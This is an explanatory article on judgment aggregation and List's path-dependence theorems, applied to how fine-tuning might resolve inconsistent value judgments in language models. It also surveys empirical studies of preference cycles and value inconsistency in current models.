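# Path dependence in making a language model's value judgments consistent

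## What does it mean to make a model's value judgments consistent?

A language model's answers to moral and practical questions sometimes contradict each other. For example, a model may endorse a general rule in one conversation and approve of an act that the rule forbids in the next. Developers can train a model until such contradictions disappear, but there is usually more than one way to repair a contradictory set of judgments. Judgment aggregation, a field between logic, economics and philosophy, studies how to combine yes-or-no judgments on connected questions. Its theorems show that the repaired set can depend on which questions came first. A procedure with that property is called path-dependent. The theorems concern formal procedures, not neural networks, and how far they apply to training is partly an open question.

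### Value judgments and fine-tuning

A value judgment is a model's answer to a question about what is right, permissible or preferable. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a model as a function that assigns to each prompt x a probability π(y | x) for every possible response y. The model's answer is a random draw weighted by these probabilities. For example, a model asked whether an assistant may tell a white lie might answer "yes" with probability 0.6 and "no" with probability 0.4. A reworded question is a different prompt with its own probabilities, which may differ from the first. Saying that the model judges white lies permissible therefore means that "yes" is its more likely answer to this wording of the question.

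A model's behavior may also differ from its answers about values. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit and Zhang, 2026) compared the values that models state with the dialogue they generate across 4,941 scenarios. The stated values did not reliably carry over into the dialogue, even when the models reasoned explicitly. So a developer could presumably make all of a model's answers on a questionnaire consistent with each other and still have an assistant that behaves differently from those answers.

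Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned from general text. In its simplest form, developers supply prompts together with good responses, and the training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that those responses become more probable. Another common form starts from comparisons. People see two responses to a prompt and pick the better one; a second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each response a score r(x, y); and training then shifts the language model towards high-scoring responses without letting it drift too far from where it began. In the ideal case, Halpern and colleagues note, the result has an exact form:

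π\*(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · exp(β r(x, y))

Here π_base is the model before this stage of training, and β sets how strongly the training favors higher-scoring answers. Suppose "no" scores one point higher than "yes" on the white-lie question. The probability of "no" then rises from 0.4 to about 0.52 if β is 0.5, and to about 0.83 if β is 2.

The reward model learns by minimising a sum with one term for each comparison, and no term requires its answer about lying in general to be logically consistent with its answer about a particular lie. The two answers are connected only because the same weights produce both. Developers rely on that connection because their examples cover a tiny part of what users will ask, but it may or may not make the answers logically consistent.

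### Agenda, consistency, completeness, closure

A small example makes it possible to say exactly what could go wrong. Take three propositions about how an assistant should behave:

- **H:** An assistant must never tell a user anything false.
- **H → N:** If an assistant must never tell a user anything false, then it must not tell a nervous beginner that a bad poem is good.
- **N:** An assistant must not tell a nervous beginner that a bad poem is good.

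These three propositions and their negations form the agenda, the set of connected propositions to be judged. Suppose a model, asked about each one separately, accepts H and H → N but rejects N, so it judges that the beginner may be told the poem is good. Answers like these, given to each proposition alone, before checking it against the others, are called initial dispositions.

The model's dispositions are complete, because for each proposition it accepts either the proposition or its negation. They are not consistent, because they cannot all be true together. It is easy to miss this. List (2002), in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, separates a weak requirement, never to accept a proposition along with its own negation, from the strong requirement that everything accepted could be true at once. The poem judgments meet the weak requirement and fail the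 strong one, so a test that only puts a question and then its opposite would find nothing wrong. (From here on, "consistency" means the strong kind.)

The dispositions also lack deductive closure, which requires accepting every proposition on the agenda that follows from those already accepted. The model accepts H and H → N, which together imply N, but it rejects N. The two failures occur together here because the dispositions are complete and weakly consistent, and List shows that such dispositions violate strong consistency exactly when they violate closure. Without completeness, a model can be consistent but not closed, as it would be if it accepted H and H → N but declined to answer about the poem.

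The three judgments form a minimal inconsistent set, meaning that all three can't be true together but any two can. The model could repair the set in three ways. It could give up the ban on falsehood. It could keep the ban and deny the conditional, perhaps by holding that praise for a poem is neither true nor false. Or it could keep both and stop flattering the beginner. Each repair produces a complete, consistent and closed set, so the definitions give no reason to prefer one.

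### The doctrinal paradox

People's combined judgments can contradict each other even when each person's own judgments are consistent. The classic example comes from courts. The law professors Kornhauser and Sager drew attention to it in 1986, and in *The One and the Many* (1993) they call it the doctrinal paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* lists Poisson in 1837 and the Italian legal theorist Vacca in 1921 as having noticed the pattern earlier.

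Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a binding contract and the defendant broke it. These two conditions are the premises, and liability is the conclusion.

| | Premise: was there a contract? | Premise: did the defendant break it? | Conclusion: is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
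| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every judge applies the law correctly. Judge 2 finds no breach and Judge 3 finds no contract, so both find no liability. But if the court takes a majority vote on each column, it reaches three conclusions that cannot all be true under the law: there was a contract, the defendant broke it, and the defendant is not liable.

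The same problem arises outside contract cases. List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, gives the general condition that majority voting can yield an inconsistent set of judgments whenever the agenda contains a minimal inconsistent set of three or more propositions, as the poem agenda does. The condition also covers preferences. Grandi (2018), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, shows this by rewriting Condorcet's 1785 voting paradox as a table of yes-or-no answers. If the columns are "A over B?", "B over C?" and "A over C?", and three voters fill in the rows as the judges did, each voter has a consistent ranking, but the majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

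The court can avoid the contradiction in two obvious ways. Under the premise-based procedure, it votes on the premises and derives the conclusion from the results. It finds that there was a contract and that the defendant breached it, so the defendant is liable. Under the conclusion-based procedure, it votes directly on liability and finds the defendant not liable. This second procedure avoids the contradiction by giving no judgment on the premises. Endriss, Grandi and Porello (2012), in *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation*, point out that it therefore gives up completeness, though a court could fit reasons to its verdict afterwards.

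In most cases the two procedures agree. When they don't, the choice of voting protocol determines the outcome (Kornhauser and Sager 2004, *The Many as One*). Kornhauser and Sager's 1993 article argued that neither procedure is always better, and that the judges should discuss which to use and hold a "metavote" on it. Which procedure finds the right verdict more often is a separate, mathematical question. The 2004 article distinguishes preferences from judgments. In its example, three friends are choosing between a bistro and a rib restaurant. Patricia prefers the bistro's food and Lisa prefers the ribs. Jane also thinks the ribs are better, but votes for the bistro because it is around the corner. A vote on reasons would make food the test by two to one, then rank the ribs higher by two to one, and so send all three to the rib restaurant, which only Lisa wanted. Kornhauser and Sager think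 the friends should clearly go to the bistro, because these are preferences, and each person has the last word over their own. Judgments are held to a standard outside the person who makes them, so the reasons behind them have a much better claim to count.

That distinction is hard to draw for language models. When a person compares two responses to help train a reward model, they may be reporting a taste or applying a standard, and we can't tell which from their choice alone.

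### Who the judges are when the subject is a model

The human annotators who label training data are the most literal candidates for the theory's judges. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent training efforts reduce annotators' split choices to a single label by majority vote and treat the minority choices as noise. Suppose three annotators label the poem agenda. One accepts all three propositions. One accepts H but denies the conditional and N. One denies H, accepts the conditional and denies N. Each annotator is consistent, but the majority labels are H, H → N and not-N, the contradictory set described earlier. A model that learned those labels faithfully would reproduce a contradiction that no annotator held. This is an inference from the formal result, not a measurement of any real dataset, and how often it happens would depend on how often annotators disagree in this pattern.

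Annotators disagree, and models tend to understate how much. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models' judgments on moral dilemmas with the distribution of people's judgments. The match was good where people largely agreed and worsened as they became more divided. On the most evenly divided dilemmas, the proportions given by GPT models of the time were off by about 0.34 on average, and even the best models often settled on one dominant answer, usually "Acceptable". Models can also serve as annotators. The method in *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) merges several models' moral scores into one reference, then adjusts the models that persistently depart from it. The method's stated aim is "coherence over correctness".

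A different reading keeps to one model and varies the wording of the questions. Each proposition is worded in many ways, and the model's answers under each wording form a row. Suppose the model answers as Judge 1 does on a third of the wordings, as Judge 2 does on another third, and as Judge 3 does on the rest. Over all the wordings, it then affirms the contract with probability two-thirds, the breach with probability two-thirds, and liability with probability one-third. These probabilities are consistent, since the model affirms both premises together on exactly one-third of the wordings. The contradiction appears only when somebody treats the more likely answer to each question as the model's judgment. Rounding probabilities to yes or no could therefore explain some of a model's apparent inconsistency, but surely not all of it, because a model can also contradict itself within a single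 wording. The theory fits such cases less well, since its standard theorems assume that each judge's answers are complete and consistent.

Principles can also take the place of judges. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, distinguish combining people's views from combining the moral considerations that bear on one decision. Their example is a content-moderation system that must decide whether to remove the war photograph known as "Napalm Girl". The image shows a naked child, which counts for removal. Its historical importance and public-domain status count for leaving it up. If an option needs at least two favourable considerations, only leaving the photograph up is permissible. If any unfavourable consideration is a veto, perhaps neither option is permissible. Baum and Slavkovik call judgments about what matters in a case evaluative, and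 judgments about what is permissible deontic. These correspond roughly to the premises and conclusions in the court example.

Principles are unusual judges, though, because many of them have no bearing on many questions, which leaves gaps in their rows. A developer who writes them into one document, or "constitution", to train a model on still faces the problem of combining them. Halpern and colleagues observe that such a document is itself a product of aggregation, and that somebody must still use discretion when its principles conflict.

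### One agent is enough

The theory does not require a crowd, although all three readings involve one of some kind. List's 2002 model starts from a single agent, "individual or group", with an initial disposition on each proposition. His example is a person who believes that the young should be free to plan their own lives, that this freedom rules out compulsory national service, that such service reduces crime, and that reducing crime would justify it. Each belief seems plausible alone, but the first two imply that compulsory national service is unjustifiable, while the last two imply the opposite. If the person takes the propositions one at a time and lets earlier decisions stand, the order can determine the conclusion. List proves that different orders can lead to contradictory conclusions exactly when the initial dispositions are inconsistent. A language model with the poem dispositions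 fits this description even if no annotators are involved. This does not establish whether training does anything like taking propositions one at a time.

Order is only one of the things that might settle a conflict. Suppose the three voters in the earlier example, whose majority preferences run in a circle, are comparing responses A, B and C to the same prompt. A reward model gives each response a single score, so its ranking can't be circular, and fitting it removes the contradiction. Halpern and colleagues explain that with unlimited data and no constraint on the scores, the standard method ranks responses by their Borda score, the probability that a random annotator prefers the response to a candidate drawn at random from the sample. If A, B and C are equally common in the sample, they tie. If half the candidates are paraphrases of B and the rest are split evenly between A and C, the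 scores become about 0.54 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.46 for C. The annotators' preferences are the same in both cases, and A wins only because the sample contains more copies of B, which A usually beats.

Developers want the judgments that survive training to match the intended values, meaning the values they want the model to act on, which their examples and principles express imperfectly. They wouldn't choose to settle a moral question by counting paraphrases. Consistent answers don't prove that a model's judgments match the intended values. *Justice After Identity* (2026) warns that models may offer polished reconciliations where real disagreement remains, and Baum and Slavkovik argue that choosing an aggregation procedure is itself a normative decision, even if no one makes it deliberately. For a model that starts out with judgments like those about the poem, the practical question is therefore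 what determines which judgments survive if training removes the contradictions.

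## How inconsistent are the value judgments of current models?

The more often a model's value judgments conflict, the more there is for training to repair. Researchers have mostly studied these conflicts through preferences, because preferences are easy to collect by showing a model two options, making it pick one, and repeating with other pairs. Here, a model "prefers" the option it picks more often.

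### Fitting one ranking to a model's choices

The best-known measurement, *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), found models surprisingly consistent. It asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, drawing on 500 short descriptions that ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty, and accepted only "A" or "B". It asked each question in both orders and pooled the answers, so a model that always says "A" counts as indifferent.

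They then looked for a utility function that would explain the choices, meaning an assignment of numbers in which the preferred outcome always has the higher number. Real choices vary, so they gave each outcome x a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x) instead of a single number. The probability that the model picks x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a value of 0 into a probability of 0.5 and a value of 1 into about 0.84. The researchers fitted the means and variances to some of the choices and used them to predict others. If a model's choices followed no common ranking, the predictions should be poor. In fact they became more accurate as models became larger and more capable. The researchers also counted cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Coin flips would produce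 a cycle in a quarter of all triples, and in the largest models the rate was below 1%.

The fit also holds on newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated it on seven, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of unseen choices on average. The evidence that more capable models have fewer cycles is weaker. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found this trend across 20 models, but some of them strongly favored whichever option came in a certain position. Without those models, the correlation between capability and cycles was still −0.60 in one dataset but only −0.25 in the other, which could easily be chance with 13 models. The paper argues that a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That's fair as a description of behavior, but choosing an option because of its position doesn't involve a value judgment about either option.

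The cycle rate depends on decisiveness as well as consistency. Suppose a model has a perfectly consistent ranking of three options but follows it in each comparison only with probability p. Its answers then form a cycle with probability p(1 − p). That is 24% if p is 0.6, close to the 25% expected from coin flips, and about 1% if p is 0.99. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models are also more decisive, which could explain at least part of the fall in cycles.

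### Ladders of better and worse outcomes

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is too easy. To find out whether a model's preferences extend sensibly to new cases, they took outcomes from the *Utility Engineering* list and made a "ladder" for each, with seven versions that differ in a single property and run from worst to best. One ladder runs from a person feeling a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes to the same person feeling happier than ever before. A language model drafted the ladders, people revised some, and a second model checked that the order of the rungs was clear, which left 100 of the 146 ladders.

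When shown two rungs of the same ladder, models picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average. The researchers then had the models compare every rung with 30 fixed alternatives from other subjects, 20 times each, with the options in each order half the time. If a model prefers better rungs, its seven win rates against a given alternative should never fall as the rungs get better. On average, only 59.5% of these sequences of win rates met that condition.

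The two percentages are closer than they look, because a sequence passes only if all six steps between rungs go in the right direction. If each step did so independently with probability 0.92, about 60% of sequences would pass. So the typical model gets most steps right, but makes enough errors that many sequences fail.

MINT's *Incoherent Values?*, a slide version from the researchers' lab, gives an example. The fixed alternative is saving one alligator from death. GLM-4.5-Hybrid, an open-weight Chinese model, picked a person's ordinary happiness over the alligator less often than it picked mild, low-key happiness. If the drop is large enough, the model has these three preferences:

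- ordinary happiness over mild happiness
- mild happiness over the alligator's life
- the alligator's life over ordinary happiness

If preferences must be transitive (if A is better than B and B is better than C, A must be better than C), these three form a minimal inconsistent set, meaning that any two are consistent but all three together are not.

If a model ranks the rungs themselves correctly, though, a drop produces a full cycle only when it crosses the halfway mark. Suppose the model picked mild happiness over the alligator in 12 of 20 trials and ordinary happiness in 8. The alligator then loses to mild happiness but beats ordinary happiness, which completes a cycle because the model prefers ordinary happiness to mild. If the counts were 18 and 14, the sequence would still fail the test, but both kinds of happiness would beat the alligator and there would be no cycle. Full cycles can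 therefore occur in at most 40.5% of sequences on average, and perhaps in far fewer.

The percentage of sequences that passed varied widely between models, and so did the effect of reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The table shows this percentage for the six models, all from 2025 or early 2026, that Ajayi and colleagues tested both with and without reasoning.

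| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |

Reasoning helped five of the six, and the three GPT-5.4 models most. Size did not help in the same way. GPT-5.4-Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 with reasoning on or off, and Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller and older model, scored 60.0% without reasoning. This is evidence against the claim that consistency simply grows with scale, although developers often train small models to imitate large ones, which blurs the comparison. The lowest score, 10.1%, belongs to a version of GLM-4.5 that had learned only from general text and had no later training. (The researchers read that model's probabilities directly instead of counting its answers, so its score isn't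 strictly comparable.)

Some of Opus 4.6's lead may come from firm views about the alternatives rather than from distinguishing better between the rungs of each ladder. A model that rejects every rung in favor of the alternative produces a flat sequence, which counts as a pass. With reasoning on, 80.1% of Opus's sequences passed, but only 58.0% showed a statistically reliable rise, so at least 22% passed without one.

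Ajayi and colleagues also found large differences between subjects. With reasoning on, 89% of sequences about life and species passed, compared with 39% of those about personal freedom. They suggest that models reproduce contradictions in their training data, which are presumably worse on subjects where people disagree. The explanation is appealing, but the evidence for it is thin because there were only four ladders on life and species, three on personal freedom and one on religion.

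### Stated and revealed preferences

A model can also rank values one way in the abstract and choose differently in a concrete case. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) uses two terms from economics to describe this: stated preferences are the principles a model gives in answer to general questions, and revealed preferences are the patterns in its choices in detailed scenarios. Rakshit and Zhang's comparison, described earlier, found such a gap between stated values and generated dialogue. Mazeika and colleagues found a partial match. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time.

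The measured gap between the values a model states and the choices it makes depends heavily on how researchers ask. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract, and then to choose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas where those values conflict. They compared the two rankings by rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. When Llama-3.1-405B always had to pick a side, the correlation was about 0.2. When it could also answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract comparisons, and the researchers dropped those answers, the correlation rose to about 0.7. Many of the mismatches under forced choice probably came from abstract comparisons on which the model had no firm preference.

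But when models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation for many of them fell to around zero or below, because so few definite choices remained. Neutral answers made up 48% to 100% of the total in the abstract comparisons, depending on the model. Telling a model its own stated ranking before the dilemmas didn't reliably improve consistency, and the Claude models became less consistent.

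### Prompts that invite opposite stances

*VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) tested whether models keep to one position when a question pushes them towards the opposite one. The researchers built about 115,000 pairs of prompts from Wikipedia sections on controversies. One prompt might ask the model to explain why it believes sweatshops harm workers, and the other why it believes they are necessary and beneficial. Another language model rated how far the two responses agreed, from −2 (complete disagreement) to 2 (complete agreement), and the researchers rescaled the average to a score from 0 to 100. A model received full marks for refusing both prompts and half marks for refusing one.

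Claude Sonnet 4 scored 68.3 and gpt-5-chat scored 19.5. In practice the scale runs from 8.1, the judge's score for responses written to conflict, to 81.5, its score for responses written to agree. Refusals account for some of the difference between models. Claude Haiku 3.5 had the highest score, 68.8, and refused 30% of the prompts. Sonnet 4 refused less than 7%, though it often replied that it lacked information. Reasoning had no consistent effect. It raised the larger Qwen3 model's score from 42.9 to 57.4 but did not change Sonnet 4's.

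A low score may not mean that a model holds contradictory values. Each prompt assigns the model a belief and asks it to explain why it holds that belief, so a model that argues both sides may just be following instructions, as a student does in a debating exercise. Gupta and colleagues count this as misalignment, and they warn that contradictory value judgments can undermine users' trust and that users can even adopt them. Their worry about users is reasonable, but the benchmark can't show whether a model has conflicting dispositions, because it can't distinguish a model with no stable view from one that argues whatever it is told to argue.

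### Random variation and stable contradiction

A contradiction between a model's value judgments reflects a conflict between its initial dispositions only if the contradiction is stable across samples. If a model approves of white lies 52% of the time, two samples may well disagree, but the model has one weak disposition rather than two opposed ones.

Asking a model the same question many times can be a misleading test of its consistency. *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models* (Du, Sun et al., 2025) tested four small models by giving each a 40-item values questionnaire ten times. Mistral-7B never changed an answer, but when the questions were slightly altered, such as by a paraphrase, a spelling error or rearranged options, only 20.5% of its answers matched the originals. Its answers were stable only when the text stayed the same, so they may not reflect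 stable judgments about values. GLM4-9B showed a different problem with repeated asking. It changed its answer at least once on every questionnaire item but never on 1,613 dilemmas with two options. The questionnaire uses a six-point scale, so even a one-point move counts as a change.

A better method is to estimate how often a model picks each option and check whether any single ranking, plus noise, could produce those frequencies. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) sets out two standards for this check, for comparisons among seven moral principles. The weaker standard requires a ranking that the model follows at least half the time on every pair, and the stricter one requires nine times in ten. If the estimates are good, a model that fails the weaker standard has a cycle in its most likely answers, which sampling noise around one ranking can't explain.

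*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested a more demanding condition. Suppose a model picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time. If its choices come from one ranking plus independent noise of the same kind on every option, it must pick A over C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. The paper found significant violations in every model and dataset it tested, so no single ranking with that kind of noise could explain the choices. Several rankings predicted them better. This resembles the earlier example of three voters who are each consistent but whose majority preferences form a cycle.

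The ladder test checks nearly the same condition, since a rung that beats another should also do at least as well against any third option. Ajayi and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from their answers, so the dips probably aren't mainly sampling noise. They define a check for how many dips exceed chance but don't tabulate its results. A dip could also come from the order in which the options are presented. If a model picks one rung whether it comes first or second, but picks the next rung only when it comes first, the win rate falls from 100% to 50%. That dip would be repeatable, but it would not be evidence of a considered preference for the alligator.

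### People change their answers too

Some of the inconsistency may come from the people whose judgments serve as training data. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each person took part in three to five sessions over up to two weeks, and six cases appeared twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. Their answers were least stable when many considerations conflicted. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) found that only 5 of 52 participants gave the same answers every time.

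A person who departs from their usual answer 10% of the time, independently on each question, would do so at least once in three connected questions about 27% of the time. Not every such change creates a contradiction, and purely random changes should tend to cancel out over a large dataset. But Keswani and colleagues argue that the changes were not just noise, because they were more common when people found a case difficult, weighed more factors or took longer to decide, and because some people changed what they considered important over time.

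These changes also made people harder to predict. One type of model, trained on each person's own answers, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable group. The participants weren't rating chatbot responses, so the figures don't transfer directly to the data developers use. But given these results, such data is unlikely to be free of contradictions, even when each label comes from a careful person.

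### Inconsistency in the strict sense

A stable preference cycle is a logical inconsistency only if preferences are required to be transitive. Most people would accept that requirement for "better than", and it is hard to see what could justify the alligator cycle. The forced choice is a bigger problem, because it makes every model's preferences look complete, whereas Mahajan and colleagues found that models often answer "depends" when they can. If a model has no settled view about happiness and alligators, forcing it to choose may produce a contradiction where there was only a gap in its judgments.

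Tests with opposite prompts can detect only a simpler kind of inconsistency, in which a model accepts both a proposition and its negation. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) makes this kind of test more exact by negating the question in a moral dilemma, so that logic determines how the answer should change. But as with the poem judgments, a model can pass such a test and still be inconsistent.

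*Incoherent by Design?* (2026) comes closest to the strict definition. It translates a model's responses into modal logic, a formal language for what is necessary or obligatory, and counts the pairs that conflict. In one scenario, a manager must decide whether to dismiss a remorseful employee who has repeatedly broken company rules. One response makes exploring alternatives a universal obligation, which conflicts with another response to the same dilemma. The count depends on the translation, because this conflict might have disappeared if the translator had read the sentence about alternatives as advice. Two sampled responses can also differ by chance.

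None of these studies asks a model about every proposition on a connected agenda, checks which answers stay the same when the questions are reworded, and then tests whether those answers can all be true together. The ladder results make it likely that some of those answers would be jointly inconsistent, but they don't show how often this would happen with principles and verdicts like those in the poem example. The rate matters because, in List's model, considering propositions in different orders can lead to contradictory conclusions only when the initial dispositions are inconsistent.

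## Why can the order of the questions decide the result?

When someone settles connected questions one at a time, each answer limits the answers they can consistently give later. If their initial dispositions conflict, they have to give up at least one, and which one depends on what they have already settled. List's 2004 journal article models this process step by step.

### The procedure

The model takes two inputs. One is the agent's initial dispositions, which List writes as a function δ. For each proposition φ on the agenda, δ(φ) = 1 if the agent is disposed to accept φ, and δ(φ) = 0 if it isn't. The negation, ¬φ, has its own value, and if both values are 0, the agent has no view on φ. The other input is a decision path, Ω, the order in which the agent considers all the propositions on the agenda.

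The agent starts with an empty set of accepted propositions and works along the path. At each proposition φ, it does one of three things:

1. If the propositions it has accepted so far imply φ, it accepts φ.
2. If they imply ¬φ, it accepts ¬φ, even if it was disposed to accept φ.
3. If they imply neither, it follows its disposition, accepting φ if δ(φ) = 1 and adding nothing if δ(φ) = 0.

The outcome set, M(δ, Ω), is everything the agent has accepted by the end. Instruction 2 is the priority-to-the-past rule, under which the agent rejects a later judgment that conflicts with an earlier one. The outcome is always consistent, even if the agent's dispositions contradict each other, because the agent never accepts anything that contradicts what it has already accepted. List compares the rule to a court following precedent and to a government keeping an earlier promise for fear of losing credibility.

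### The same dispositions, opposite verdicts

Suppose a user asks an assistant how to cut a board on a table saw and wants only the steps. Should the assistant add a safety warning anyway? Five propositions bear on the question:

- **P:** The assistant should respect the user's choice about what the answer contains.
- **P → ¬R:** If the assistant should respect that choice, it should not add a warning the user did not ask for.
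- **Q:** The warning prevents injuries.
- **Q → R:** If the warning prevents injuries, the assistant should add it.
- **R:** The assistant should add a warning the user did not ask for.

These have the same logical form as List's example about compulsory national service. Suppose the assistant is disposed to accept all five. To keep the example short, suppose also, as List does, that it considers each proposition together with its negation, so that rejecting one means accepting the other. The table shows two paths the assistant could take.

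| Step | Starting from the user's choice | Starting from the injuries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accepts P | Accepts Q |
| 2 | Accepts P → ¬R | Accepts Q → R |
| 3 | Rejects R, because P and P → ¬R imply ¬R | Accepts R, which Q and Q → R imply |
| 4 | Accepts Q | Accepts P → ¬R |
| 5 | Rejects Q → R, because Q is true and R is false | Rejects P, because R and P → ¬R imply ¬P |
| Verdict | No warning | Warning |

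The assistant has the same dispositions on both paths and makes only valid inferences, but it reaches opposite verdicts and ends up with different principles. Starting from the user's choice, it concludes that preventing injuries is not enough to justify the warning. Starting from the injuries, it concludes that it need not respect the user's choice about the answer at all, even though only one sentence about table saws was at stake.

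A small change of order can change which judgment goes wrong. If the assistant starts from the user's choice but considers Q → R before Q, it still rejects the warning. It then accepts that it should add the warning if the warning prevents injuries, so it has to conclude that the warning doesn't prevent injuries. The assistant has given up a factual belief because of a moral commitment. In *Framing as Path Dependence*, Gold and List (2004) treat whether people ever do this as an empirical question and decline to rule it out.

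The five propositions can come in 120 different orders, which is few enough to count the results:

| Verdict | What gives way | Number of orders |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | P | 46 |
| Warning | P → ¬R | 46 |
| No warning | R and Q | 14 |
| No warning | R and Q → R | 14 |

So an order picked at random leads to the warning about 77% of the time. The warning is more common because it has two sources of support, the argument from injuries and the assistant's separate disposition to accept R. The assistant reaches the other verdict only if it accepts both P and P → ¬R before it considers R and before it has accepted both Q and Q → R. The result is still path dependent, because the order can change the verdict even though one verdict is much more common.

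### When the order matters

List distinguishes two degrees of path dependence. A process is weakly path-dependent if two paths give different outcome sets, M(δ, Ω₁) ≠ M(δ, Ω₂). It is strongly path-dependent if two paths give contradictory ones, so that for some proposition φ,

φ ∈ M(δ, Ω₁) and ¬φ ∈ M(δ, Ω₂).

The warning example is strongly path-dependent on all five propositions, because each survives on some paths and fails on others.

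List's Theorem 1 gives the exact condition for this. The process is strongly path-dependent on φ if and only if the dispositions are inconsistent with respect to φ. That means there are two sets of propositions, Ψ₁ and Ψ₂, such that the agent is disposed to accept everything in both, each set is consistent by itself, and

Ψ₁ ⊨ φ and Ψ₂ ⊨ ¬φ,

where ⊨ means "implies". For the warning, Ψ₁ can be {Q, Q → R} and Ψ₂ can be {P, P → ¬R}.

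The proof rests on Gold and List's lemma that some path leads the agent to accept φ exactly when the agent is disposed to accept every member of some consistent set that implies φ. If such a set exists, a path can start with its members and then go straight to φ. The agent accepts all the members, because they don't conflict with each other and nothing came before them, and then it must accept φ because they imply it. Conversely, if the agent accepts φ on some path, either it was disposed to accept φ, in which case φ alone is the required set, or the propositions it had already accepted implied φ. The agent may have accepted some of those only because earlier ones implied them, but tracing the implications back always leads to propositions that it was disposed to accept. These are consistent with each other, because the accepted set always is, and they imply φ. Applying the lemma to both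 φ and ¬φ gives the theorem.

Any inconsistency in the agent's dispositions makes at least one proposition strongly path-dependent. A largest possible consistent subset of the propositions the agent is disposed to accept must leave out at least one of them. For any left-out proposition ψ, the subset must imply ¬ψ, because otherwise ψ could be added without contradiction. So the subset supports ¬ψ even though the agent is disposed to accept ψ.

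One conflict about warnings doesn't make all of an assistant's judgments depend on order. In classical logic a contradictory set implies every proposition, but the theorem requires Ψ₁ and Ψ₂ each to be consistent, which keeps the conflict from spreading to unrelated judgments. If the assistant is also disposed to accept that it should reply in the user's language, and nothing else on the agenda bears on that, it will accept it on every path.

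Theorem 2 covers agents whose dispositions are complete, meaning they have no gaps, and never include both a proposition and its negation. For these agents, the process is strongly path-dependent on φ if and only if the dispositions fail to be deductively closed with respect to φ or ¬φ. In the example, the assistant is disposed to accept P and P → ¬R but not ¬R, which follows from them. To show path dependence, it is therefore enough to find one consequence of the agent's judgments that the agent doesn't accept, without trying different orders.

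Consistent dispositions can still leave weak path dependence. According to Theorem 3, if the dispositions are consistent, there are paths with

φ ∈ M(δ, Ω₁) and φ ∉ M(δ, Ω₂)

if and only if the dispositions are not deductively closed with respect to φ. Suppose that an assistant accepts P and P → ¬R, has no view about the warning, and considers nothing else. If the warning comes up last, the assistant concludes that it should not add one. If the warning comes up first, the assistant leaves the question open, accepts the other two propositions, and never returns to draw the conclusion. No path leads it to add the warning, so the order decides only whether it reaches a verdict. Language models often answer "depends" when they can, as Mahajan and colleagues found, so this milder case may be common among them, although nobody has tested that directly.

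An agent may not know which case it is in, because an inconsistency like the one in the poem judgments is easy to miss. Gold and List point out that the agent would have to work out what every set of its judgments implies to be sure of finding it. Five judgments form 31 non-empty sets, and twenty form more than a million.

### What determines the path

The theorems prove that contradictory paths exist, but an agent may never take them. Gold and List therefore separate a logical condition, the inconsistency in Theorem 1, from an empirical one, which is that real circumstances lead the agent along two paths with different results. Some of the 120 orders in the warning example may never occur in practice.

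They suggest that the wording of a question can determine the path. Their main example is an experiment by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, who asked people to choose between two vaccination programs against a disease expected to kill 600. One program would save exactly 200 people. The other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. In the group that read about the programs in terms of lives saved, 72% chose the certain program. A second group read about the same programs in terms of deaths, and 78% chose the gamble.

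Gold and List explain this by supposing that a person is disposed to accept two principles, that it isn't worth risking that nobody is saved and that it is unacceptable to consign some people to certain death. In this case the two principles imply different choices. If the options are described in terms of lives saved, the person thinks first of the principle about saving people, reaches a verdict, and stops before considering the other.

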